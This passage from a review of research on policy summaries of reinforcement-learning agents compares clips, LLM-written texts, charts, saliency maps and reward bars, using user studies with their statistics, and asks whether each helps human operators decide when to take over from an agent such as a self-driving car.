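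A precision of 0.84 means that about two claims in a text of twelve are counted as wrong. Some of these may be true, since two minutes of video can't show everything an agent does. All the experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The scores also weight all claims equally, so an error about the example car's behaviour on an empty road would lower the score as much as an error about the left lane.

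Admoni and colleagues print one complete summary, for the key-and-door agent, and it contains several mistakes. It refers to 70 episodes, although the log had 50. This error is harmless and probably comes from the prompt, which gives 70 steps as the maximum length of an episode. A more serious error is the statement that the agent seems to have a limited range of vision and has to move closer to distant objects to detect them. In fact this agent could see every square in front of it, and the researchers had trained a separate short-sighted agent for contrast.

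The summary also describes no failed episodes and reports no evidence of the agent getting stuck, yet the agent failed to open the door in about 7% of 500 test episodes. At that rate, a log of 50 episodes should contain three or four failures, and the chance of it containing none is only about 3%. Someone deciding when to step in needs to know about those failures more than any other episodes.

Both versions of the study used gpt-4-turbo, which is far weaker than current language models, so a newer model may well make fewer such mistakes. Some of these mistakes are also easy to prevent, because an ordinary program can count the episodes and failures in the log and put the correct figures into the text.

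### People prefer the text but don't identify agents better

The same project compared the texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in a study of 192 people, using three agents that had to fetch a key and open a door. One went efficiently to its goal, one was short-sighted, and one acted at random. In the first task, people watched a two-minute video of an agent and then rated a text and a set of clips about it. The text scored higher on all eight qualities they rated, including clarity, completeness and usefulness. When asked which was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, 75.5% chose the text.

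Some participants said they had to interpret the clips themselves, whereas the text gave reasons for the agent's actions. One believed the text had revealed the agent's strategies and code. But the language model was given only the log and had no access to the neural network that chose the actions, so any reasons in the text are guesses.

In the second task, people received either a text or clips for each of three agents and picked the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than random guessing, and *From Actions to Words* reports no significant difference between them on any question. The odds ratios from the earlier version were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so neither format was consistently better. The text group was significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate.

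The evidence suggests that people like reading text, but doesn't show that they learn more from it. Text that makes an operator more confident without making her more accurate could be dangerous, because she might be slower to take over.

Admoni and colleagues suggest combining video clips and written text by showing a clip of each pattern that the text describes. An operator could then read that the car speeds up in the left lane, watch it happen, and notice if the clip doesn't fit the sentence. This wouldn't reveal anything that the text omits.

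### Charts and teams of agents

A clearer test of form compares two presentations of the same content. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) makes this comparison for a team of robots on a search and rescue mission. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a robot has found the victim, and counts how often the team moves from one situation to another. It then uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the most probable sequence of situations from the start of the mission to its end.

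One study showed a robot team's route either as an animation or as a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage. In one example, a drone and a ground robot first rescue a victim together, then two ground robots clear an obstacle, and finally the drone puts out a fire. Each of the 116 participants used both formats. They answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation, but they rated the chart significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

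The difference in accuracy is large, but the questions suited the chart. One asked which robots were needed to remove an obstacle, which a chart shows directly. An animation might do better on questions about what a situation looks like just before something goes wrong.

The chart assumes a single plan for the whole team. If each robot follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings, some tasks may happen in either order. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) represent such a team's work as a diagram with one node per task, labelled with the robots that carry it out. Their algorithm draws an arrow from each task a robot completed to the next one that robot completed, then deletes any arrow that a longer route makes redundant. Suppose robot 1 fights a fire and then helps clear an obstacle, while robot 2 rescues a victim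 and then helps with the same obstacle. Arrows lead from the fire and the victim to the obstacle, but none connects the fire with the victim, because the order of those two tasks isn't fixed.

The test compared the diagrams with a separate graph for each robot, shown side by side. For nine robots and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 nodes and the separate graphs had 534 in total. This comparison favors the diagrams, because each one covers a single episode and the graphs cover 100. In this setting, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so one diagram leaves out a lot of what the team might do.

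Boggess and colleagues tested the two approaches on 20 people. They converted the diagrams into a table of which robot does what and a list of rules about order, and showed the three most frequent plans with their likelihoods. On average, people answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with this version and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a significant difference (p ≤ 0.01). With the separate graphs, people had to compare the graphs themselves to find out which robots work together. A supervisor needs to know this before halting a robot, because stopping robot 2 on its way to the obstacle may leave robot 1 waiting there for help.

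### Adding explanations of single decisions

Clips show what an agent does but not what it was responding to. Huber and colleagues tried to add this information with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the agent's choice. They laid the maps over clips of three Pac-Man agents with different priorities. One played for the normal score, one played only for special pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

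One study divided 133 people into four groups and showed them summaries of five clips, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without maps. People picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones. They also chose the better player in each of three pairs of agents.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Average score for picking objects | Pairs judged correctly |
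|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.5 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Better clips helped people pick the right objects, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They also helped people choose the better player, although this difference was significant only without maps (p = 0.014). The maps made no significant difference to either task, although the rise from 54% to 65% with random clips came close to significance (p = 0.062).

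One likely reason is that people couldn't follow the highlighting while the video was moving, although they could pause it. Many also didn't know how to interpret it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention covered many parts of the screen, but it had not learned what was important. A driver could make a similar mistake with the example car. If the map highlights the lorry ahead, she may conclude that the car has noticed the danger and will brake.

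Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the maps with *reward decomposition*. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind of reward and chooses actions by their sum. For a car with rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping right, this is

Q(s, a) = Q_speed(s, a) + Q_change(s, a) + Q_right(s, a)

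A bar chart of these parts shows which reward to expect from each action. Because the bars take time to read, Septon and colleagues put them next to still images instead of video. They again compared four groups, which saw either selected or random moments, with bars or as short videos without them. Participants had to work out which of two rewards an agent gave more weight. After screening, the highway study had 127 participants and eight examples per agent, and the Pac-Man study had 159 participants and five examples per agent.

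People with the bars did better in both studies, significantly so on the highway (p between 0.014 and 0.018) and more strongly in Pac-Man (p < 0.001). Choosing moments with HIGHLIGHTS helped people without bars only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). When people had the bars, selected moments were no better overall than random ones, though they may have helped when an agent's priorities were closely matched. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and people judged it correctly 55% of the time with bars and selected moments, 44% with bars and random moments, and 26% with selected moments alone. The difference between 55% and 44% may be due to chance.

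Bars that display an agent's priorities are bound to help with questions about its priorities, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. The study also can't separate the effect of the bars from that of the still images. For a takeover decision, a bar showing the expected penalty from a crash would be more useful. The highway study had no such bar, although the Pac-Man study had one for dying. If a car's crash bar were close to zero as it closed on a lorry, the operator could see that the car wasn't predicting a collision. But the bar would be available only if the car's designers had trained it to estimate the crash penalty separately.

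### How many examples people will watch

A summary has to be short because people have limited time and attention. Huber and colleagues showed five moments, each with the ten states before it and the ten after it. The resulting summary contains 105 of the recording's 10,000 states, or about 1%, and takes roughly 14 seconds to watch.

Five clips can cover only two faults if each clip of a failure is paired with one of good driving, as the merging study by Huang, Held and colleagues suggests. If the car also brakes too late in heavy rain and misjudges motorcycles, the operator will have to discover at least one of its faults on the road.

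Still images can show more at once. In one version of the coloured-board task, Lage and colleagues drew six trajectories of four actions each as coloured arrows, next to the situations in which people had to predict the agent's moves. Viewers could look back and forth between the two without replaying anything. This works for a board that doesn't change, but a single picture of a highway doesn't show how fast the gap to a lorry is closing.

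A written summary can cover many situations in one sentence each, but it isn't always quick to read. The complete summary printed by Admoni and colleagues has just over 500 words and takes about two minutes to read, roughly as long as the video the experts watched. Much of it is general praise for the agent's navigation, and an operator could learn more about when to step in from a single sentence about the failed episodes.

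Menkes and colleagues have the most direct evidence on length. They used summaries of five episodes in their main experiment, partly because pilot participants said seven felt too long and partly because of how their search algorithm performed at different lengths. Whole episodes take longer to watch than the few-second clips in HIGHLIGHTS summaries, so the limit may not apply to those. The *From Actions to Words* study used 20 very short clips.

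The pilot shows what people found tedious, which may differ from what they could learn from. Ratings were a poor guide to accuracy in several of these experiments, and Septon and colleagues found that the bars improved people's answers without making them more satisfied than video clips did. A sixth or seventh episode might still have taught people something, though not if they were so bored that they stopped paying attention. None of these studies varied the length of the summaries while keeping everything else the same, so showing five episodes is more a convention than an experimental finding.

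### Which forms researchers have tested for takeovers

Menkes and colleagues had people make a takeover decision using videos of whole episodes, and Huang, Bhatia and colleagues did so using examples of critical states. Both experiments varied which examples people saw, but not the form of the examples. People who were given SySLLM's texts, the robot charts and diagrams, saliency maps or reward bars only had to identify, compare or describe agents, or answer questions about them.

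The results may not carry over to takeovers. A driver closing on a lorry has a few seconds to recognize the situation. If she watched the clips, she has already seen what it looks like, but if she read a summary, she has to remember a sentence and apply it to the road. That may be easy if the rule is "take over in the left lane", and much harder if it is "take over when the vehicle ahead is slower than usual". An experiment could test this by giving one group the clips and another the sentence, then measuring when each group takes the wheel.

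## Tests of understanding that involve no takeover

Testing a summary on real takeovers requires putting people in charge of an agent and then working out when each of them should have stepped in. Most studies avoid this by using a *stand-in task*, a test question that replaces the takeover decision. For example, people watch summaries of two agents and say which one plays better. The more closely the question resembles an operator's takeover decision, the more we can learn about operators from the answers.

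### What each task measures

An operator who follows the threshold rule has to recognise a situation, predict what the agent will do, judge how likely that is to end badly, and weigh that risk against the drawbacks of taking over. Each of the usual stand-in tasks tests part of this process.

| Task | What a good result shows | What the operator could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better agent | She can judge average skill | Where the agent fails |
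| Predict the next action | She knows what the agent will do in that situation | Whether the action is a mistake, and how costly |
| Identify the summarized agent | She recognises its behaviour when she sees it again | Which parts of the behaviour matter |
| Identify the agent's goal | She knows which rewards drive its behaviour | Where it fails to earn them |
| Say where the agent struggles | She knows which situations are risky | Whether the risk justifies a takeover |
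| Rate helpfulness or confidence | She likes the summary or feels ready to decide | Anything about the agent |

The car that drives best on its own isn't always the best one to supervise. Of the two cars compared earlier, the one that crashes less often would be the right answer in a test that asks which agent is better, but an operator does worse supervising it because its crashes follow no pattern.

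Lage and colleagues asked their participants to predict the agent's next action, which is closer to what an operator does. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) compare several such tests in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They note that next-action questions are easy to mark, because the researcher only has to run the policy on the same state. But people can sometimes guess the answer, and one action reveals little about a task that takes hundreds. As with the log-likelihood score, a test made up mostly of empty road also reveals little about what someone knows of the left lane.

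Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking people which change to a situation would make the agent act differently. This would be a good test for the example car, because an operator who wrongly blames the lorry will answer that the car would brake if the lorry were a bus, while one who understands the fault will answer that it would brake if it were in another lane.

### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

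Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with three Pac-Man agents that differed only in how long they had trained. After 200, 400 and 2,000 games of training, the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

The first experiment, with 40 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS clips with random clips and with clips from the beginning of play. The second, with 48 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS, its diversity variant and random clips. Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio is the odds with one kind of clip divided by the odds with another. The last column shows how often people would choose correctly with the better clips if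 they were right half the time with the others.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Correct choices, if the other clips gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first-seen clips | 12.09 | 92% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, first experiment | 2.38 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 3.06 | 75% |
| Diversity variant against random clips | 5.15 | 84% |
| Diversity variant against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 4.2 | 81% |

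In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over random clips only in the comparison between the middle and best agents. The best and worst agents differed so much that random clips were often enough to tell them apart, and the two weakest were hard to tell apart with any summary. When the data from both experiments were combined, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on all three pairs.

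The diversity variant helped people choose between the two weakest agents but made no significant difference for the other pairs. People often explained their choices by mentioning a clip in the weakest agent's summary of a ghost catching Pac-Man. The varied clips had shown them a failure, and operators also need to see failures when deciding whether to take over.

First-seen clips made the best agent look reckless, probably because of the risks it took early on. One participant predicted that its game would end before the weakest agent's because of its "risky turns". Unlike the HIGHLIGHTS clips, the first-seen clips also did not show the agent's skill at escaping the ghosts, eating a power pellet and then eating the ghosts.

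These experiments are good evidence that selected clips help people rank agents of clearly different skill. Amitai and Amir found the same in a preliminary test with Frogger agents, but people struggled with HIGHLIGHTS summaries in their main experiment, where all three agents were competent. Supervisors usually oversee competent agents too, since few people would use a bad one for a task like driving a car.

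### Saying where an agent needs help

Sequeira and Gervasio asked people about agents' weaknesses, which matter more to an operator than how the agents rank. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. The three Frogger agents were a strong player, a more cautious one that could see cars from further away, and one penalised so heavily for falling into the river that it never learned to jump onto the logs. Participants believed they were watching human players. They said where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help to improve.

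The study used 11 kinds of summary, most with four clips of about five seconds each. For the last two questions, Sequeira and Gervasio calculated how far people's comparison of the three agents was from the truth, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. This table shows seven of the 11 kinds.

| Situations in the clips | Ability to reach advanced levels | Need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
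| Rare | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Most favourable | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Least favourable | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| A single sequence from difficulty to success | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw only frequent situations judged relative ability very well but the need for help badly. Those who saw only rare situations showed the opposite pattern, and those who saw a mixture judged both well. This is another reason to pair a clip of the example car in the left lane with one of its ordinary driving. The exact figures deserve less weight because they depend on how the researchers converted ratings and game results into probabilities.

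Clips of the least favourable moments made the agents look equally bad, and people underestimated the strong player. The summary with one clip of each kind also did poorly, although it had six clips and covered the widest range of situations. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused people. Half of the clips in that summary also showed rare or uncertain moments, which made the agents look worse than they were. Selecting clips by many criteria at once may therefore be less useful than it seems.

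No summary showed people what was wrong with the agent that avoided water. They thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main problem was getting onto the logs. The scoring of this question was also doubtful, because it treated the places where an agent died as the places where it needed practice. This agent usually died when a car hit it, so a viewer who correctly identified the river as the problem would have scored badly. An operator needs to know both where the harm happens and which earlier decision leads to it. If the example car always crashes in the left lane, the best moment to step in may be just before it moves there.

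### Matching a summary to its agent

In another common test, used in *From Actions to Words*, people see a summary and pick out the agent it came from. They can pass by noticing any feature that sets the agent apart. If only one of three cars ever crashes, a viewer can identify it by the crash alone, without learning that it has trouble in the left lane.

In the pilot by Menkes and colleagues, crashes distracted people from speed and lane changes, which shows how this test can go wrong. Participants saw summaries that had scored high, medium or low on the selection measures, and the other cars drove very differently from the summarized one. Menkes and colleagues give no figures for the size of this bias, but they concluded that their scores may need additional rules of thumb.

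The bias matters because speed and lane changes come before the crash. An operator who remembers only that the car hit something knows it can fail, but she won't recognise when it is about to. A designer could reduce the problem by stopping the clip shortly before the impact, or by asking viewers what the car did in the ten seconds before it.

### Judging whether an agent has got worse

Agents also change after people have learned to supervise them. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell when a change is harmful. Their 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a board with lava, and corrected its moves. A program then searched a small set of trained policies and chose the new policy that agreed best with the corrections. This happened five times.

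One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A choice was correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 boards.

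People who saw the contrasting board made the most correct choices, and the benefit was largest when the new policy was worse. In those cases, they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected (p = 0.0002). In the group that received only a notice, 65% of the changes improved the average score. Someone who accepts every change will therefore usually be right, but will also accept every harmful one, like an operator who never takes over because the car usually drives well.

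The result is limited in practice because the program found the contrasting board by using the same scoring rule that determined the correct answers. Designers of a real agent may not know what its users want precisely enough to write such a rule.

### How people feel about a summary

Participants in that study were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of demonstration. Satisfaction averaged 4.98 for the corrected board, 4.90 for the contrasting board and 4.61 for the random board, with no significant differences. Participants rated the corrected board higher than the contrasting one for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (p = 0.042). The corrected board may well have shown this better, but it did little to help them spot changes for the worse.

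Confidence was an equally poor guide to how well people chose in the HIGHLIGHTS experiments. In both experiments, selected clips could lead to better choices than random clips without making people more confident. When people chose between the best and worst agents, the diversity variant made them more confident than basic HIGHLIGHTS did, but it didn't significantly improve their choices.

Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may not know what a summary omits. Five clips of the example car in its good lanes look as complete as five clips that include the left lane. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since people were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with the misleading first-seen clips for two of the three pairs.

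Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found a wider gap between how well people thought they understood an agent and how accurately they answered questions about it. They asked 100 people which of four goals a Pac-Man agent had, including the odd goal of losing a life quickly. Each explanation covered a single moment in the game rather than the whole policy. People answered correctly 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent in a similar situation and 28.7% of the time with a sentence stating its next action, when guessing would give 25%. Yet they rated their understanding almost the same, at 3.56 out of 5 for the video and 3.50 for the sentence. With the sentence, people who said they were "very confident" in an answer were right 20.8% of the time.

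Ratings are still useful, because an operator won't study a summary she finds tedious or confusing. But people may well learn less from the highest-rated summary than from another one.

### Whether good answers lead to good decisions

The most direct evidence on stand-in tasks comes from research on AI advice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave people a stand-in task and a real decision with nearly the same explanations. Both tasks used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

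In the stand-in task, 183 people predicted the system's answer. In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the system's advice and its explanations. This table compares the results.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Stand-in task: people who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
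| Real task: people who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences and trust both reversed between the tasks. Seeing similar meals helped people catch the system's errors in the real task (p = 0.01), which is the closest thing here to a useful takeover, but the stand-in task didn't predict this benefit. It was a better guide to overall accuracy, which didn't differ significantly between the two explanations in either task.

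Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because people paid different amounts of attention to the system's explanations. People have to study an explanation to predict the system's answer, but when they are making their own decision they can skip it and accept the advice. A small follow-up fits this idea. In it, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which made them pay more attention. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the stand-in task.

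The researchers repeated both experiments with almost identical set-ups and got the same main results, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. But they still come from one comparison of two explanations in one setting. They show that a stand-in task can mislead, but not how often. The analogy with policy summaries is also imperfect, because an operator studies the clips before she sets off, when she has nothing else to do. Her attention is more likely to fail later, when she has to connect the road ahead with a clip she watched the week before.

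Later work has mostly built on this result. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, calls for stand-in tasks with a proven link to real ones. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) argues that being able to predict a system's output is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for making good decisions with it. It cites the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

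An experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues shows that even a test of the real decision can mislead if its conditions are unrealistic. An earlier study, in which half the purchases were fraudulent and all mistakes counted equally, had found that explanations helped professional analysts detect fraudulent purchases. Amarasinghe and colleagues brought back the same analysts, used the true fraud rate of 15%, measured mistakes by lost revenue, and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. They found no evidence that the explanations helped. Because they changed several things at once, it isn't clear which change mattered most.

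The share of dangerous situations and the harm from mistakes can both change which summary looks best. Suppose that after watching summary A, people take over in 90% of dangerous situations and 20% of safe ones, and after summary B, in 70% and 5%. If half the test situations are dangerous, A leads to 85% correct decisions and B to 82.5%. If 5% are dangerous, as they might be on a real road, the figures are 80.5% for A and about 94% for B. But if 5% are dangerous and we count each missed danger as a loss of 100 and each takeover as a loss of 5, A is better again, with an average loss of about 1.7 per situation compared with 1.9 for B.

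The study of policy changes offers some more encouraging evidence, because it measured both how well participants judged the agent and whether they chose to rely on it. After the five changes, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next round, with a bonus that depended on the score. In the group that saw contrasting boards, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). Solomon and colleagues found no such difference in the other groups. So the demonstrations that helped people judge changes also seem to have helped them decide when to rely on the agent. However, participants made this decision once, before the round began, and couldn't step in halfway through.

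### Why researchers still use stand-in tasks

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter? (2026)*, participants predicted an AI system's decisions in 20 trials where neither general knowledge nor visual intuition could help them. The paper argues that helping people predict a system is a minimum requirement for explanations, because an explanation that fails to do so under such controlled conditions is unlikely to improve people's decisions in practice.

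This is a sensible reason to reject a bad summary, though the requirement isn't absolute. An operator could learn that the example car is dangerous in the left lane without knowing whether it will speed up or brake there. She would fail a question about the car's next action but still take over at the right time. A question about where the car is dangerous would test what she does know.

Stand-in tasks are also cheap. The prediction task in the nutrition study took seven minutes on average and cost two dollars per person, while the decision task took ten minutes and cost five. Tests with professionals or driving simulators cost far more. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that requiring realistic tests for every new idea could slow the field. Many researchers don't test their explanations with people at all. Towers and colleagues cite a review of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning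 agents, of which only 16 included a user study.

These tests also have the advantage of usually having a known right answer. The researcher knows which Pac-Man agent scores more and can check what the agent does next, but the right takeover decision differs from one operator to the next.

Questions that stand in for a takeover can also show why an operator failed to take over. If she doesn't step in as the car enters the left lane, she may not have known that it would speed up, or she may have known and hesitated. A better summary would help only if she didn't know. Asking her to predict the car's next action would distinguish these explanations, which a record of her takeovers can't do.

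Researchers could find out which stand-in tasks are worth using by giving the same people a summary, several kinds of question and then a series of chances to take over. The best questions would be the ones whose answers predict who takes over at the right moments. Menkes and colleagues ran both a matching pilot and a takeover experiment, but they don't report whether the summaries that helped people identify an agent also helped them decide when to stop it.

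## Tests in which people decide whether to take over

In two experiments by Huang and colleagues and one by Menkes and colleagues, people saw examples of an agent's behaviour and then said where they would take over from it. They never actually took over, so their answers are only stated intentions. But the answers do concern the operator's own decision, unlike answers about which agent is better or what an agent will do next.

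### Pong with deliberately faulty examples

In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, a paddle's move matters a great deal when the ball has almost reached it and hardly at all when the ball is moving away. Huang and colleagues showed 72 people six paused moments from the game and asked which ones required the program to make a particular move. People agreed on two. After learning something about a program, they said whether they would take control from that program at each of the same six moments.

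There were six groups, so about twelve people in each. One group learned only that the program won 95% of its games. The others saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand:

- a correct set, in which the program made the right move in every critical state;
- an incomplete set, with no example of the paddle having to move up at once;
- two sets that treated a harmless moment as critical, one of them more obviously wrong than the other;
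- a set in which the program made a wrong move in a critical state.

The researchers built the sets by hand, so they knew what a careful viewer should conclude. For example, someone who has seen the incomplete set should take over when the paddle has to move up, but not at the other critical moment, because she has seen the program handle a similar one.

People who had seen the wrong move reacted most strongly. They trusted the program less than people who had seen the correct set did, were less willing to use it, and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took control more often at one of the two critical moments (p = 0.05) and at a weakly critical moment (p < 0.01). The other faulty sets did not significantly lower people's ratings. People who had seen those sets tended to take control more often at the two critical moments, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.11). After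 the incomplete set, a takeover was justified at only one of those two moments.

The correct set produced the result that looks worst for summaries. Almost half of the people who saw this set took control at a critical moment, although they had watched the program do the right thing in similar moments. Still, they tended to take control less often than people who knew only the win rate.

The people who chose to take over may still have been convinced by the good examples, because taking over had no downside in the experiment. Under the threshold rule, an operator in that position should take over whenever she is less likely to make a mistake than the agent is. Someone who thinks the program hits 95% of such balls and that she would hit 99% should say yes every time. A real takeover in Pong means playing the game for a while, and some of these people might have left the program in control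 if they had had to do that. "Almost half" of a group of twelve is also only about five people.

### Two driving policies with similar crash rates

The second experiment used real policies instead of sets made by hand. Huang and colleagues trained one driving policy for 10,000 rounds and another for only 3,000. The two crashed about equally often, but the less trained one failed in some simple situations that the other could handle. Sixty people, in three groups, saw both policies. One group watched each policy in its ten critical states, another in randomly chosen states, and the third on a one-minute drive. Everyone then looked at nine paused traffic scenes, seven of them critical, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to take control.

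If the examples work, people should take over more often from the worse policy, and this difference should be larger with critical states than with the other material. The experiment found that the effect of policy quality depended on what people had watched, which statisticians call an *interaction* (F(2, 777) = 5.30, p = 0.005). People who had seen critical states took over significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups did not do so significantly more often.

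The trust ratings differed in the same direction, but neither the interaction (p = 0.1) nor the follow-up comparisons were significant. This fits the poor record of ratings in other studies of summaries. However, people who saw critical states did agree more with the better policy's classification of states as critical (F(1, 19) = 7.92, p = 0.01).

The main result is probably weaker than its p-value suggests. The figure of 777 in the test is far larger than the number of people because the analysis treats each person's seven ratings of the same policy as separate pieces of evidence. It accounts for some people being more willing to take over in general, but if someone dislikes one policy and rates it lower in all seven scenes, it counts that dislike seven times.

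The analysis also combines the seven scenes. The worse policy was known to fail in two scenes that the better policy could handle, but the combined score can't show whether the extra takeovers happened in those two. An operator who only thinks the car is a bit worse and needs more watching would produce the same result as one who knows where it fails. With the example car, the first operator would take over in all four lanes.

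People who saw critical states were also less likely than the others to take over from either policy, and what people had watched significantly affected the rate overall (F(2, 57) = 5.57, p = 0.006). Huang and colleagues interpret the lower rate as greater trust. But both policies crashed every several hundred time steps, partly because they could only steer and the traffic around them was slower. An operator who could brake would have had good reason to take over from either.

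### Choosing which of two scenes to interrupt

Menkes and colleagues used a car with a planted fault that made it either only speed up or only slow down in the leftmost of four lanes. The 160 participants watched a summary of five episodes with either a high or a low log-likelihood score. A high score means that the summary helps a program predict the car's actions.

Each person then answered ten questions. For each question, they saw two paused driving scenes and chose the one in which they would stop the car and take manual control. Five questions had a right answer because the car was about to act badly in one of the scenes. The other five had no clear answer and did not count.

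People who had seen a high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to pick out driving in the left lane as needing intervention. The effect was probably modest. If the groups were equal in size and the statistical test was two-sided, the p-value implies a difference of just over a third of a standard deviation, which is likely to be around half a question on a five-question test.

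This is still the most direct evidence that choosing the right episodes helps people decide where to intervene. The right answers come from a fault the researchers built in, so it is clear what a good operator should do. The five unscored questions also made it harder for participants to guess what the experiment was about.

But choosing between two scenes tests only whether people know where to intervene, because they just have to say which scene is worse. Someone who would never take over on a real road can get all five questions right, and so can someone who would take over at every bend. The experiment doesn't test timing either, because the researchers chose when to pause, whereas drivers have to notice for themselves when a decision is due.

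The experiment also had no group that saw no summary, so it can't show that a summary is better than none. It compares good summaries with poor ones, and a poor summary may do harm. For instance, if the low-scoring episodes led people to suspect lorries, some of the difference would come from people the summary had misled. Participants faced no penalty for taking over, and they didn't drive afterwards. Menkes and colleagues left their two scores based on Q-values for later experiments.

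### Two ways to be better at taking over

Researchers need two rates to measure whether people take over at the right moments. The *hit rate* is the share of the agent's errors at which people take over. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe moments at which they take over. Both rates can rise just because people have become more nervous, so reporting only one is misleading.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, uses the two rates to separate how well someone tells danger from safety (her *sensitivity*) from how much evidence of danger she needs before she acts (her *response threshold*). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026),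 which is about tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response threshold = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 40% gives −0.25. Someone who takes over at random has a d′ of 0, however often she does it. A negative threshold means she takes over readily, and a positive one means she is reluctant to.

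Suppose the agent is about to make an error in 10% of moments, and a takeover always prevents the resulting loss L but itself causes a loss of 5. People in group A, who have studied one summary, catch 80% of errors but also take over in 40% of safe moments. People in group B, who have studied another, catch 60% of errors and take over in only 10% of safe moments.

If the penalty for a missed error is 100, group A loses 2 per moment from missed errors (0.1 × 0.2 × 100). It also takes over in 44% of moments, which adds 2.2, for a total loss of 4.2. Group B loses 4 from missed errors and 0.75 from taking over in 15% of moments, for a total of 4.75.

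| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Response threshold | −0.29 | 0.51 |
| Loss per moment if an error costs 100 | 4.2 | 4.75 |
| Loss per moment if an error costs 50 | 3.2 | 2.75 |

Group B is better at telling danger from safety, but it does worse than group A when the penalty for an error is above 72.5. So a researcher who claims that one summary is better for takeovers has to state the penalties for a takeover and an error. Neither group does well when the penalty for an error is 100, since an operator who took over at every moment without looking would lose 5.

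Group B's problem is also much easier to fix. In the bell-curve model behind these formulas, the best policy is to take over when the scene is at least β times as likely to come up before an error as at a safe moment, where

β = (1 − p)/p × c/(L − c)

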